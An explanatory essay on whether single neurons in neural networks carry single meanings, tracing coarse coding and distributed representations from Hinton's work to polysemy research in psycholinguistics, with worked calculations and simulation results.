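# Whether single neurons in neural networks have single meanings

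## Neurons, words and what it means to label them

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron outputs one number for each input, and training adjusts the connections between neurons until the network does its task. Nobody decides in advance what a given neuron should respond to, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the network has learned. The obvious way to start is to label each neuron with what it responds to, such as curves or dog heads. These labels can only be right if a single neuron has a single meaning, and many neurons don't seem to have one.

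The standard example comes from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in this network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Feature Visualization* (2017) had already shown this neuron, unit 55 of layer mixed4e, responding to cats, foxes and cars.

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars does not seem to be detecting a property they share. One candidate, discussed on the introductory site AISafety.info, is sleekness. If the neuron detected sleekness, other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should activate it too, but the site reports that they do not appear when researchers generate images that activate neurons of this sort. Olah and colleagues report that the images generated for unit 55 contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no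 subtler property common to all of them. There could still be a shared property that no one has thought of, but anyone who believes there is one needs to provide evidence for it.

A neuron can respond to several different things and still have a single label. Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to balls of very different appearance, and "balls" describes them all. A third responds to dog heads facing left or right, and "dog head" covers both. The only label that fits the cat-and-car neuron is a list of the things it responds to.

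Lists are awkward for anyone who wants to trace a computation through the network. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, Olah and colleagues point out, the one connection between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can examine separately. They did not think the situation hopeless: after thousands of hours with individual neurons they believed that the typical neuron, or sometimes a combination of neurons, was understandable. That was a judgement about image models. For language models, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites a 2020 study by Geva and co-authors, in which the neurons of a small model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. (The patterns behind an average like that could still be related to one another, as the kinds of ball are.)

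### What a neuron computes

The neurons at issue here sit mostly in the MLP layers (the letters stand for "multi-layer perceptron") of language models. Current language models are mostly transformers, a design in which the model keeps a list of numbers for each word or word fragment of the text, and each layer adds something to that list. In an MLP layer, every neuron multiplies each number in the list by a weight of its own, sums the products, adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ, a constant b and a nonlinear function σ, the neuron's activation is

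a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

A simple choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a neuron might have two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of 0.5. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.5, so the activation is 5.5. Inputs of 1 and 3 give 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the activation is 0.

The layer then multiplies the activations by a second set of weights and adds the results back to the list. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the whole operation as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the incoming list. Each row of W₁ holds one neuron's incoming weights, and each column of W₂ holds what that neuron contributes when it is active. (Many recent models use gated variants, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, with the nonlinearity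 applied to one of them.) Understanding a neuron therefore requires knowing both what switches it on and what it then adds to the model's computation, but a label usually describes only the first.

The activation vector of a layer is the list of its neurons' activations. It is a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. A direction between the axes is a weighted mixture of neurons and, like a single neuron, gives one number for each input. A feature is a property that the network represents, and researchers often take it to be a direction in this space. Since there are infinitely many directions but only finitely many axes, we need a reason to expect features to lie along the axes.

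The reason is that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Suppose the sums for two neurons are 1 and −1. ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that one lies along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1), the original point has coordinates (0, √2). Neither coordinate is negative, so a ReLU that acted along these axes would leave the point unchanged. The result therefore depends on the axes, and the network uses the neurons' own, which researchers call a privileged basis. The running list that passes from layer to layer (the residual stream) has no privileged basis, as Barez and colleagues explain, because no operation there singles out individual coordinates.

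This is a reason to look at single neurons, but not a guarantee. Where the basis is privileged, features can line up with neurons but need not, as Bereska and Gavves (2024) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. The early evidence was mixed. *Feature Visualization* cites one study that found random directions as meaningful as neurons and another that found neurons interpretable more often. It also reports experience that fell between the two findings, with random directions often looking interpretable, but at a lower rate than neurons.

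### How a neuron gets its label

The usual way to label an artificial neuron is to run a large collection of inputs through the network, record the neuron's activation on each, and describe what the inputs with the highest activations have in common. Neuroscientists have long used a similar method, showing an animal many images and noting which ones make a given brain cell fire most. For a language model, the inputs are passages of text. Another model can write the descriptions. Researchers have used GPT-4 to write short explanations for neurons in GPT-2, an older language model with about 307,000 neurons.

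Top examples can mislead, because they show what accompanies a high activation but not necessarily what causes it. For image models, researchers can check by starting from random noise and changing it step by step to raise the neuron's activation, until a picture emerges. Everything in that picture is there because it raised the activation. But this method tends to give one extreme picture, which may not be enough to label the neuron. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron whose picture had eyes and downward curves, so "top of a dog's head" would have been a fair label. The researchers then generated several pictures under a rule that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so a better label was something like "fur texture". The dataset photographs that activated the neuron broadly fit this label, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled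 dog fur.

A label can also be too narrow if it is based only on the images that activate a neuron most strongly. If a neuron responds slightly more to cats than to cars, its top thirty images may all be cats. Olah and colleagues ran unusually thorough checks for this problem on a family of curve neurons. They drew artificial curves at many angles, rotated photographs until one neuron stopped responding and the next in the family started, read the incoming weights, and finally set weights by hand that reproduced much of the neurons' behaviour. They still acknowledged that the neurons might, in rare cases, respond to something else.

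Barez and colleagues also ask for evidence about a neuron's effects. In their example, a neuron stands for blue if its activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and if changing that activation shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things. A list of top examples gives evidence about the neuron's response to "blue", but not about whether its activation stays near zero for other words or whether the output depends on it.

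### One unit for each item, or one pattern for each item

Giving each neuron one label suits a network that uses a local representation, in which one unit stands for one item. The well-known example is a "grandmother neuron", which responds only to grandmothers. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. Four units that are either on (1) or off (0) are enough to show the difference.

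| Item | Local | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1000 | 1100 |
| car | 0100 | 1010 |
| boat | 0010 | 0101 |
| tree | 0001 | 0011 |
| lamp | no unit left | 1001 |
| shoe | no unit left | 0110 |

In the local scheme, every unit has an accurate one-word label, and four units represent four items. In the distributed scheme, two units are on for each item, and the same four units represent six. (They could represent more if any number of units could be on, since four on-off units have sixteen patterns.) Labeling the first unit by its triggers gives cat, car and lamp. The code is still exact, because each item has its own pattern. The first and second units, for example, are on together only for cat. Identifying every item therefore requires looking at whole patterns rather than one unit.

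A network can spread its items over many units and still have units that a short description fits. The patterns in the table are arbitrary, but if the first unit were on for cat, dog and horse, the label "animal" would fit it, even though it would still take part in many patterns. Barez and colleagues trace the discussion of distributed representation back to a 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors. They also cite a paper by Hinton from the same year, in which a network learned distributed representations whose neurons encoded interpretable features of the concepts.

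### Words with several senses

Words often have more than one meaning too, and linguists have had terms for this for much longer. A word sense is one of the interpretations a word can take in context. In polysemy, one word has several related senses, as "chicken" does in "pet chicken" and "roast chicken". In homonymy, one form has unrelated meanings, as "bank" does in "river bank" and "financial bank". *The Advantages and Disadvantages of Semantic Ambiguity* (Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson, 2000) notes that dictionaries give unrelated meanings separate entries but group related senses under one.

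Polysemy is far more common than homonymy. *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous* (Trott and Bergen, 2023) cites estimates from a 2004 paper by Rodd and co-authors that about 7% of English words are homonymous and about 84% are polysemous. *Polysemy* (Haber and Poesio, 2024), a survey of the research, cites a figure of about 4% for homonymy and estimates for polysemy ranging from 40% of frequent words to practically every content word.

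Some of that spread probably arises because it is hard to decide whether two uses of a word are separate senses, and whether those senses are related. A common test is to mention the word once and apply it to both uses. Trott and Bergen discuss "paint": it sounds odd to say that one person is painting a portrait and another, who is painting stripes on a road, is doing so "too", which suggests two senses. But the same pairing sounds fine in a sentence about applying the colour evenly. Word history is also an unreliable guide, since "flour" and "flower" come from the same French word but now seem unrelated. A single word can also have both related and unrelated senses. *Semantic ambiguity effects on traditional Chinese character naming* reports that "bank" has two dictionary entries, with six senses under each. Haber and Poesio therefore apply the terms "homonymy" and "polysemy" to pairs of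 interpretations rather than to whole words.

The distinction between related senses and unrelated meanings shows up in behaviour, even if it is blurred. Rodd and colleagues asked people to decide as quickly as they could whether a string of letters or a spoken sound was an English word. People responded faster to words with many senses than to words with few, and more slowly to words with unrelated meanings, although this slowing was statistically significant only for spoken words.

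Interpretability researchers describe neurons with terms that sound much like those linguists use for words. A monosemantic neuron has a single meaning, though researchers dispute what this requires. A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several things that seem unrelated. Despite the name, the cat-and-car neuron therefore looks closer to "bank", a word with unrelated meanings, than to "chicken", whose meanings are connected.

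This leaves two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether coarse coding explains why single labels fail for neurons in large models. Coarse coding is an older theory on which units have broad, overlapping ranges and the combination of active units identifies the item. Olah and colleagues attribute such neurons to superposition, in which a network packs in more features than it has neurons, and it is not obvious whether this is the older theory under a new name. The second question is whether a word with several senses is the same kind of thing as a neuron with several triggers. Coarse coding could explain how a network holds the senses of "chicken" but not why one neuron responds to both cats and cars.

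## How broadly tuned units carry precise information

Coarse coding began as a way to avoid needing too many units. In *Shape Representation in Parallel Systems*, Hinton (1981) asked how a network of simple units could recognise shapes. Such a network has to represent the position (three dimensions), orientation (three) and size (one) of each part of an object. If it distinguishes 100 values on each of these seven dimensions and has one unit for every combination, it needs 10¹⁴ units for each type of part. Hinton proposed using broadly tuned units with overlapping ranges instead. The active units together can then specify a part's position, orientation and size precisely, even though each unit specifies them only roughly.

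Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart gave a fuller account in *Distributed Representations* (1986), starting with a single dot on a flat surface, which is much simpler than a shape.

### A dot in a square

Suppose 100 units, each either on or off, represent the position of a dot in a square with sides of length 1. The code for a position is the set of units that are on. Hinton and colleagues define accuracy as the number of different codes that occur as the dot moves a standard distance, here in a straight line across the square.

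One option is to give 50 units a vertical strip each and the other 50 a horizontal strip each. A dot turns on one unit of each kind, and the code distinguishes 50 positions along a horizontal line. This works well for one dot, but with two dots the code may not show which horizontal position goes with which vertical one, which is known as the binding problem. For example, dots at the bottom left and top right turn on the same four units as dots at the bottom right and top left.

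We can avoid this confusion by cutting the square into a 10 × 10 grid and giving each cell its own unit. In this local representation, two dots in different cells can be told apart. But a line across the square passes through only 10 cells, so the 100 units distinguish only 10 positions along it. In general, accuracy is proportional to the square root of the number of units, or to the kth root in k dimensions.

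In coarse coding, each unit covers a circle instead of a cell. The circles overlap, and they all have the same radius r and randomly placed centres. As the dot moves along its line, the code changes every time the dot enters or leaves a circle. The line crosses a circle when the circle's centre lies within r of the line, in a band of width 2r and length 1, which has area 2r. With n centres spread over the square, about 2nr of them fall in the band, and the line crosses the edge of each of those circles twice. The code therefore changes about 4nr times, and accuracy is proportional to n·r.

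With 100 circles of radius 0.1, the line crosses about 20 circles and the code changes about 40 times. If we double the radius to 0.2, the line crosses about 40 circles and the code changes about 80 times.

| Scheme (100 units) | Units that one dot turns on | Positions told apart along a line | Information per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 grid | 1 | 10 | 0.08 bits |
| Circles of radius 0.1 | about 3 | about 40 | 0.20 bits |
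| Circles of radius 0.2 | about 13 | about 80 | 0.55 bits |

The last column suggests why larger circles help. An on-off unit carries the most information, one bit, when it is on half the time. If p is the fraction of the time it is on, it carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. A unit in the grid is on for only one dot position in a hundred, so we usually learn almost nothing by looking at it. (The bits don't simply add up across units, since overlapping circles partly repeat each other.)

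These figures ignore the edges of the square. A circle near the end of the line may have only one of its two crossings inside the square. If we count only the crossings inside, a line through the middle has on average about 37 and 67 rather than 40 and 80. Hinton and colleagues also mention a small error that occurs when a dot enters and leaves a circle without crossing any other edge, and so returns to its previous code. They consider this negligible if many circles contain each point. That is a fair assumption for the larger circles, but less so with radius 0.1, where about 4% of the square lies outside every circle and all of those gaps share one code.

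### More dimensions, more gain

The same argument works in k dimensions, where the zones are balls rather than circles. A line crosses the balls whose centres lie inside a cylinder of radius r around it. The cylinder's length is fixed and its cross-section has k − 1 dimensions, so its volume is proportional to r^(k−1). Accuracy is therefore proportional to n·r^(k−1).

Hinton and colleagues apply this to a six-dimensional feature, the end of an edge in three-dimensional space. Doubling the radius of the zones multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32, without adding any units. In one dimension, the exponent is zero because a zone is a stretch of the line, which has two ends however long it is. Hinton notes in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* that coarse coding therefore doesn't help in one dimension.

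Hinton's 1981 paper had derived the same relationship by fixing the accuracy and calculating how many units it requires. A circle of radius r distinguishes two dots a small distance s apart only if it contains one and not the other, so its centre has to lie in one of two thin crescents, each with an area of roughly 2r × s. Larger circles have larger crescents, so fewer circles are needed to make it likely that at least one centre falls in a crescent. In k dimensions, the number of units needed is proportional to 1/r^(k−1). For Hinton's seven-dimensional parts, doubling the radius would cut the number of units by a factor of 64. He acknowledged that the argument is hard to prove formally, because r has to be much larger than s, and how much larger depends on the number of dimensions.

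This also works when the zones are arranged regularly. The lecture slides use three grids of large cells, each shifted relative to the others. If a large cell is three small cells wide, a square of 81 small cells needs nine large cells per grid, or 27 units in all, ignoring the borders. Each small cell lies in a different combination of three large ones. *Value Cell Encoding Strategies* (Sullins, 1985) gives the general formula. If the fine grid has N cells along each of k dimensions and the large cells are D times as wide, then D shifted grids need N^k/D^(k−1) units in total, while a fine grid needs N^k. To locate the dot, a decoder counts how many active large cells cover each small cell. Only the small cell that contains the dot is covered by all D.

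### Where it breaks down

That procedure assumes that there is only one dot. With several, two dots can together turn on every large cell that covers a third position, and then you can't tell whether a third dot is there. Coarse coding therefore works only if the items present at any one time are sparse. Hinton and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, that the diameter of a zone should be about equal to the distance between items that are present together. The code can locate an isolated dot very accurately and still be poor at showing that there are two dots close together.

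We can see the same problem in the small distributed code from the previous section, where cat was 1100, car was 1010 and shoe was 0110. If a network tries to hold cat and car at once by turning on all the units of both, the result is 1110. Both units for shoe are now on, so shoe seems to be present too. Rosenfeld and Touretzky (1988), in *Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories and Their Properties*, call such a false item a ghost, and they worked out how many items a memory can hold before ghosts become likely. For N units assigned to items at random, with S possible items and a tolerated probability P that any ghost appears, the number m that it can hold at once is approximately

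m ≈ 0.368N / ln(S/P).

So doubling the number of units doubles the capacity, while the number of possible items matters only through its logarithm.

Rosenfeld and Touretzky checked the formula against DCPS, a rule-following system that Touretzky and Hinton had built from neuron-like units. Its memory has 2,000 units and stores triples of letters from a 25-letter alphabet, so there are 15,625 possible triples. The formula gives a capacity of 51 triples at a 1% chance of a ghost. Rosenfeld and Touretzky ran 10,000 trials, storing random triples until a ghost appeared, and found an actual capacity of 48. A memory with one unit for each triple would need almost eight times as many units, but it could hold all 15,625 triples at once without a ghost. The coarse memory is therefore the better choice only when it never needs to hold more than a few dozen triples at once.

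Coarse coding also makes it hard for other units to respond differently to nearby items. A representation is useful only if it affects other units, and the simplest assumption is that its effect is the sum of the effects of the units that are on. Nearby items turn on nearly the same units, so their effects are nearly the same. In the square with circles of radius 0.2, two dots 0.01 apart differ on average in less than one unit, out of about 13 that are on. A unit that receives input from these units gets almost the same input for both dots, so it is hard to make it respond to only one. Hinton and colleagues conclude that coarse coding is useful only if the effect an item should have is roughly the average of the effects its neighbours should have. They think this is nearly always true of spatial tasks at a fine enough scale. The overlap can even be an advantage, since what a network learns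 about one position carries over to nearby positions.

They also warn that coarse codes tend to become coarser when they interact. They tentatively suggest having the units within a representation inhibit one another to counter this, but leave the idea to further research.

A more serious reservation is that the units in these derivations are perfectly reliable switches, with no noise. Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, studied units that fire with some randomness and measured accuracy by Fisher information, which indicates how precisely the stimulus could be estimated from the responses. They found that broader tuning often improves accuracy but sometimes reduces it, depending crucially on the number of stimulus dimensions. *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces* (2004) continues this work for stimuli confined to a limited range, and finds that narrow tuning is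 better in one and two dimensions, while from three dimensions upwards there is an optimal width. The gain in our square might well disappear, then, if the units were noisy. The case for broad tuning is stronger where an item varies in many ways at once, as in the problem Hinton started with.

### Units that stand for sets

Most things a language model has to represent are not positions in a space. Hinton and colleagues extend coarse coding to discrete items by treating a set of items like a zone. Each unit stands for a set, and the active units together identify the item that their sets have in common. The four-unit code works this way, since cat is the only item in both the first unit's set and the second's.

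The efficiency argument still applies, but some sets are much more useful than others. Hinton and colleagues recommend sets for which membership implies something about membership in other sets, because a connection between two units can then express the implication. For example, an item in the set of birds is probably also in the set of things that lay eggs. In the four-unit code, membership in the first unit's set (cat, car and lamp) implies little.

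The sets also need to suit the task. In one of their examples, "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not, and a decision unit should turn on only for the words. Suppose its inputs are units for single letters, such as one that is on for every string beginning with "w". Together, "wig" and "leg" contain the same letters in the same positions as "weg" and "lig". The two words therefore produce the same total input as the two non-words, whatever the connection strengths, and no threshold can separate the words from the non-words. Adding units for the pairs "wi" and "le" solves the problem. These are still units for sets, since "wi" can begin more than one string. The same chapter uses larger sets of words in a network that maps spelling to meaning.

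### A broad label and several labels

A unit in a coarse code can have a label that is accurate but not very informative. For one of the larger circles, "a dot within 0.2 of this point" is exactly right, because the unit is on for every dot that fits the description and off for every dot that doesn't. But the circle covers about an eighth of the square, so locating the dot more precisely requires looking at the other units as well. This is a kind of failure, but it differs from that of the cat-and-car neuron, which can only be labeled with a list.

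A unit like the cat-and-car neuron would be on in two separate parts of the square, say a small circle near the bottom left corner and another near the top right. If each circle has a radius of 0.02, the unit responds to only 0.25% of the square. It is far more selective than the coarse unit but needs two labels instead of one. Being broad and having several meanings are therefore separate properties. The derivation of coarse coding concerns only breadth, because every zone in it is a single connected region.

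Some units in brains do have several separate ranges. Grid cells, which respond to an animal's location, are active at many regularly spaced places. Blanco Malerba, Pieropan and colleagues compare units of this general kind with single-peaked units in a 2022 preprint, *Random Compressed Coding with Neurons*. As a stimulus changes smoothly, the activations of a group of units trace out a curve. Several peaks per unit make the curve longer and more tangled, so nearby stimuli are further apart on it and noise blurs them less. But two distant stimuli can also end up close together, and then a little noise can produce a very large error. Broader tuning does not have these effects. In their model, many single-peaked units feed into a few others through random connections, and making the first units broader makes the responses of the others smoother.

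Whether a range counts as connected depends on how the items are laid out. Dots have a given layout, but cats and cars don't, so someone who believes that the neuron detects sleekness is in effect proposing a layout in which cats and cars are neighbours. A set of arbitrary items may have no natural layout, and what matters then is whether its members share a property that can be described briefly.

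Rosenfeld and Touretzky describe two systems that differ in this way. Each unit in DCPS has six randomly chosen letters for each of three positions and is on for any combination of them, which makes 216 triples. They note that such a unit has no simple interpretation, since its letters have nothing in common. The other system, a model by Rumelhart and McClelland that learns verb forms, represents words as triples of neighbouring sounds. Its units respond to features of the sounds, so one might be on for a stop consonant followed by a voiced consonant or long vowel and then a nasal. The labels are not exact, as the feature for stops also covers fricatives and high vowels. A unit for an "interrupted" sound between two vowels would cover 12 × 9 × 12 = 1,296 triples, six times as many as a DCPS unit, but it can still be labelled in a few words.

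Both systems use coarse codes, and their designers chose the sets. In a language model, training determines the sets, and we can't infer from the efficiency of coarse coding whether those sets will have short descriptions.

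## How coarse coding accounts for words with several meanings

Coarse coding makes it hard for a network to treat similar items differently, and words seem to require that. "Cat" and "car" differ by one letter, and their spelling doesn't help anyone guess what they mean. (Hinton and colleagues mention small exceptions, such as "sneer", "snarl" and other words starting with "sn", which often mean something unpleasant to do with the lips or nose.) The obvious solution is to give each word its own unit, which the right letters switch on and which then switches on the right meaning. Hinton and colleagues chose this problem because it looks like the best case for local representation. They argue that if shared units can handle it, shared units can certainly handle tasks with more regularity.

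### Words that share units

Their network has three layers. Each unit in the bottom layer stands for a letter in a particular position, such as "c" in first place. Each unit in the top layer stands for an element of meaning, and a word's meaning is a set of these elements. Hinton and colleagues admit that this is contentious, since on a rival view only a word's relations to other words define its meaning. The middle layer is made of "word-set" units, each of which switches on for any word in a certain set. A simple test on the letters has to determine which words belong to the set, which might be all the four-letter words with a given beginning. No word-set unit can stand for all the words that mean "nice", because the letters don't show which words those are.

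A word-set unit sends input to every element that occurs in the meaning of any word in its set, so it sends input to many elements that don't belong to the meaning of the current word. Suppose "cat" turns on three units. One stands for words that begin with "ca" (cat, car, cap), another for words that end in "at" (cat, hat, bat), and the third for words that begin with "c" and end with "t" (cat, cot, cut). The element "animal" gets input from all three, since "cat" is in every set. "Worn on the head" gets input from the first unit because of "cap" and from the second because of "hat", but not from the third, because no word in its set means something worn on the head. Each element has a threshold just below the number of active word-set units, so it switches on only if all of them send it input. "Animal" therefore switches on and "worn on the head" stays off, though both would have switched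 on if only the first two units had been active.

The unit for "ca" words has a short, exact label if we go by spelling, but labelling it by meaning takes a list that includes cats and cars. So whether a unit has a single label can depend on which properties of the items we consider. Plaut and McClelland make a similar point about the interactive activation model, a network for recognising words. Its letter units are local representations of letters but distributed representations of words.

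### How often a wrong element gets through

Hinton and colleagues calculate how large the sets can be before the network makes mistakes. Let p be the proportion of words whose meaning contains a given element, w the number of words in each set, and u the number of word-set units that a word turns on. Now take an element that is not part of the correct word's meaning. An active unit sends it no input only if none of the other w − 1 words in the set has that element, which has a probability of (1 − p)^(w−1). The unit therefore does send input with a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^(w−1). The element switches on by mistake only if all u units send it input, and the probability of that is

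f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u.

If each set contains only one word, f is zero, as expected of a local representation. The table gives results for larger sets when u = 10 and p = 0.01. Each unit serves w words and each word uses u units, so there are w/u words for every unit. The last column assumes 1,000 elements in all, so an average word has ten.

| Words in each set (w) | Words per unit (w/u) | Chance that a given wrong element switches on (f) | Wrong elements per word |
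|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | almost none |
| 40 | 4 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 |
| 80 | 8 | 0.0024 | 2.4 |
| 160 | 16 | 0.10 | about 100 |

With sets of 40 words, the network needs only a quarter as many units as there are words, and only about one word in 80 activates a wrong element of meaning. With sets of 160, wrong elements far outnumber right ones. Turning on more units for each word does not necessarily help. With 100 active units per word and sets of 400 words, there are still four words per unit, but the probability f that a given wrong element becomes active is 0.16.

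The scheme also depends on each element being rare. If an element occurred in a tenth of all meanings, then with ten active units and sets of 40, f would be 0.85. The middle units can therefore be unspecific only because the top units are fairly specific.

The formula treats the other words in each set as independent draws from the vocabulary. With sets based on spelling, a word that resembles "cat" is likely to share several of its sets, so the real error rate would probably be somewhat higher. But Hinton and colleagues point out that the calculation also leaves out two things that would reduce errors. Training could adjust individual connections wherever mistakes are common, and connections among the elements could favour familiar combinations.

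### Twenty words and a missing unit

They tested both of these in a small simulation with 30 letter units, 20 word-set units and 30 elements of meaning. The network learned 20 three-letter words with random meanings. Each element had a 0.2 chance of being part of a word's meaning. Elements this common would cause problems for the simple version of the network. If each word turned on ten units and each unit served ten words, f would be 0.24. But after long training, the simulated network produced exactly the right meaning 99.9% of the time.

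Hinton and colleagues then removed single word-set units. In a network with one unit for each word, this would destroy one word and leave the others intact. In this network, removing a unit typically made errors slightly more common for several words. In 10,000 tests the network got 140 meanings wrong, and 83 of those errors were exactly the meaning of another word. This can hardly be chance, since 30 on-off units have about a billion possible patterns and the network had learned only 20 of them as meanings. With a unit missing, the input was less specific, and the connections among the elements sometimes completed the wrong familiar pattern. Hinton and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, in which someone might read "peach" aloud as "apricot".

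In another test, they added noise to all the connections of the word-set units, which reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%. The network then relearned the words much faster than it had first learned them. Accuracy also improved on words left out of the retraining, because every connection helps store every word. If each word had its own unit, retraining some words wouldn't improve accuracy on the others.

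The evidence that sharing saves units comes from the formula, not the simulation. The simulation used 20 word-set units for 20 words, the same number it would have needed with one unit per word.

### One spelling with two meanings

So far, every word has had one meaning. Suppose "bank" has two in the simple network, a lender and a riverside. Every active word-set unit then sends input to the elements of both meanings, and all of those elements pass the threshold. The network produces a blend of the two that can't be used as either meaning.

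Hinton and colleagues solve this with competition among the elements. The letters activate both meanings, but once context gives one of them an advantage, its elements suppress those of the other. They credit this account to a 1984 network described in Kawamoto and Anderson's *Lexical Access Using a Neural Network*. Kawamoto and Anderson trained it on six dictionary entries, including two for "wind", the noun for a kind of weather and the verb for turning something. The network had 64 units, with 16 each for spelling, pronunciation, part of speech and meaning. The noun appeared in training three times for every two appearances of the verb.

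Kawamoto and Anderson tested the network by setting the spelling units to "wind" and letting activity circulate until every unit had reached its upper or lower limit. With no other input, the network settled on the noun, which was more frequent. When they also partly activated the verb's meaning, as a sentence about clocks might, the network settled on the verb if this cue was strong enough. Both meanings were active at first even when the cue favoured one, which agrees with experiments on human listeners that they cite. Cues also made the network faster. After 5,000 training trials, it took 20 steps to settle on "wind" from the spelling alone and 11 with a cue.

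This is a reasonable account of "bank", but coarse coding contributes little to it. Competition between the two meanings resolves the ambiguity, and a network with a single unit for "bank" could have the same competition if that unit activated both meanings. The Kawamoto and Anderson network did spread each meaning over all 16 of its meaning units, but each pattern was mathematically independent of the others, so the weather sense of "wind" was no closer to the turning sense than to furniture. This suits homonyms, but it cannot represent two senses as close.

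### Senses that overlap

Coarse coding is more useful for a word like "chicken", whose meanings are related. If similar meanings have similar patterns, the bird and the meat can share many of their active units and differ in the rest. Hinton and colleagues also note that small changes to the connections can gradually split one stable pattern into two closely related ones. New senses could develop this way, without a definite point at which the network adds one. A network with one unit for each concept would have such a point, because it either assigns another unit or doesn't.

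The idea reached linguistics under the name "coarse coding". The essay collection *Continuity in Linguistic Semantics* includes Catherine Harris's chapter "Coarse coding and the lexicon", followed by a chapter on the verb "cut" by David Touretzky, who had worked on coarse-coded memories. More recently, *Contextual modulation of language comprehension in a dynamic neural model of lexical meaning* (Stern and Piñango, 2024) modelled the many uses of "have" as regions of a space with two continuous dimensions: how closely two things are connected and how unequal they are in control. The word itself is a single node in their model, so only the meaning is spread out.

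But overlap alone does not explain why people recognise words with many senses faster than words with few. Overlap between two senses should reduce the interference between them, but even with no interference, the word would only be as easy to recognise as a word with one meaning. Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson (2001) make this point in *For Better or Worse* and look for something that would make a word with several senses easier to recognise.

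Rodd and colleagues used networks with 100 spelling units and 200 meaning units, all connected to one another. Once trained, such a network moves from its starting state to a stable pattern, like a ball rolling into the nearest valley. The starting states that lead to a given pattern are its attractor basin. In the first simulation, ambiguous words had one spelling and two random meanings. One of the earlier networks that had seemed to show an advantage for such words was wrong 74% of the time, often because it got stuck in a blend of two meanings. Rodd and colleagues used a better learning rule, which raised accuracy on ambiguous words to as much as 98% in some conditions. Wherever accuracy exceeded 90%, unambiguous words had an advantage of 11% to 41% in settling time. Human results for words with unrelated meanings, such as "bark", go in the same direction.

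Their second simulation treated related senses as small variations on a core meaning. At each presentation of one of these words, up to five of its 200 meaning units changed at random. With five units changing and 16 presentations of each word, the network took 623 cycles to settle, compared with 578 for words with a fixed meaning. Rodd and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought the variation would widen the word's basin and so make it easier to enter.

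They concluded that random changes are a poor model of how a word's senses differ. Twisting an ankle involves pain and twisting the truth does not, but no sense of "twist" involves having legs. A more realistic model would give each word a range of possible features, only some of which are on in a given context. In their account, related senses lie within one wide basin, which makes the word easier to recognise, while unrelated meanings lie in separate basins that compete. This single mechanism accounts for both effects seen in people. But the human results came first, and an initially plausible version of the theory predicted the wrong direction, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

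In the team's later model, from 2004, words with many related senses settle faster than unambiguous words at first but more slowly later on, as Hoffman and Woollams (2015) explain in *Opposing Effects of Semantic Diversity in Lexical and Semantic Relatedness Decisions*. This implies that such words should be easier when a rough impression of meaning is enough, as when people decide whether something is a word, and harder when a task requires a more exact meaning.

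Hoffman and Woollams found this pattern by measuring how much the contexts in which a word appears differ from one another, rather than by counting its senses. "Spinach", which mostly appears in texts about food, scores 0.99, while "chance" scores 2.08. Students recognised high-scoring words 12 milliseconds faster on average, although the effect was weak when the analysis treated words rather than people as the sample (p = 0.096). But they were slower with high-scoring words when judging whether two words were related in meaning, both when the correct answer was yes and when it was no.

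Homonyms behave differently in that task. People are slow to say that "vampire" and "bat" are related, presumably because the sports meaning suggests the answer "no". They are not slow to reject "sandwich" and "bat", since both meanings of "bat" give the same answer. A word that varies across contexts seems to have a vaguer meaning that is harder to compare with anything, which is what we would expect if its uses share a broad region of meaning. (Their measure does not separate homonyms from other words, but Hoffman and Woollams took homonymy into account when they analysed recognition times.)

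### Are senses stored separately?

The alternative is that people store each sense as a separate entry, as a dictionary does. The best-known evidence comes from Klein and Murphy (2001). Trott and Bergen summarise one of their experiments, in which people saw a phrase such as "wrapping paper" and later had to recognise the repeated word. They did worse if it reappeared in "liberal paper" than in "shredded paper". *Polysemy in the Mental Lexicon* (2008) describes another of the experiments, in which people read "daily paper" and then either "liberal paper" or "lined paper". The second phrase was harder to process when the sense changed, and the added difficulty did not differ reliably between related and unrelated meanings.

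That is difficult for coarse coding to explain, because switching between senses that share most of their pattern should be easy. *Semantic polysemy and psycholinguistics* (Devitt, 2021) also argues for separate meanings, claiming that the language itself usually encodes each sense of a polysemous word and that the hearer works out which one the speaker has selected.

Switching between senses of a word could take extra time even if the senses are not stored as separate entries. "Wrapping paper" and "liberal paper" differ in sense, but their contexts also differ more than those of "wrapping paper" and "shredded paper". If meaning is a position in a continuous space with no boundaries, a longer move through that space could take more time.

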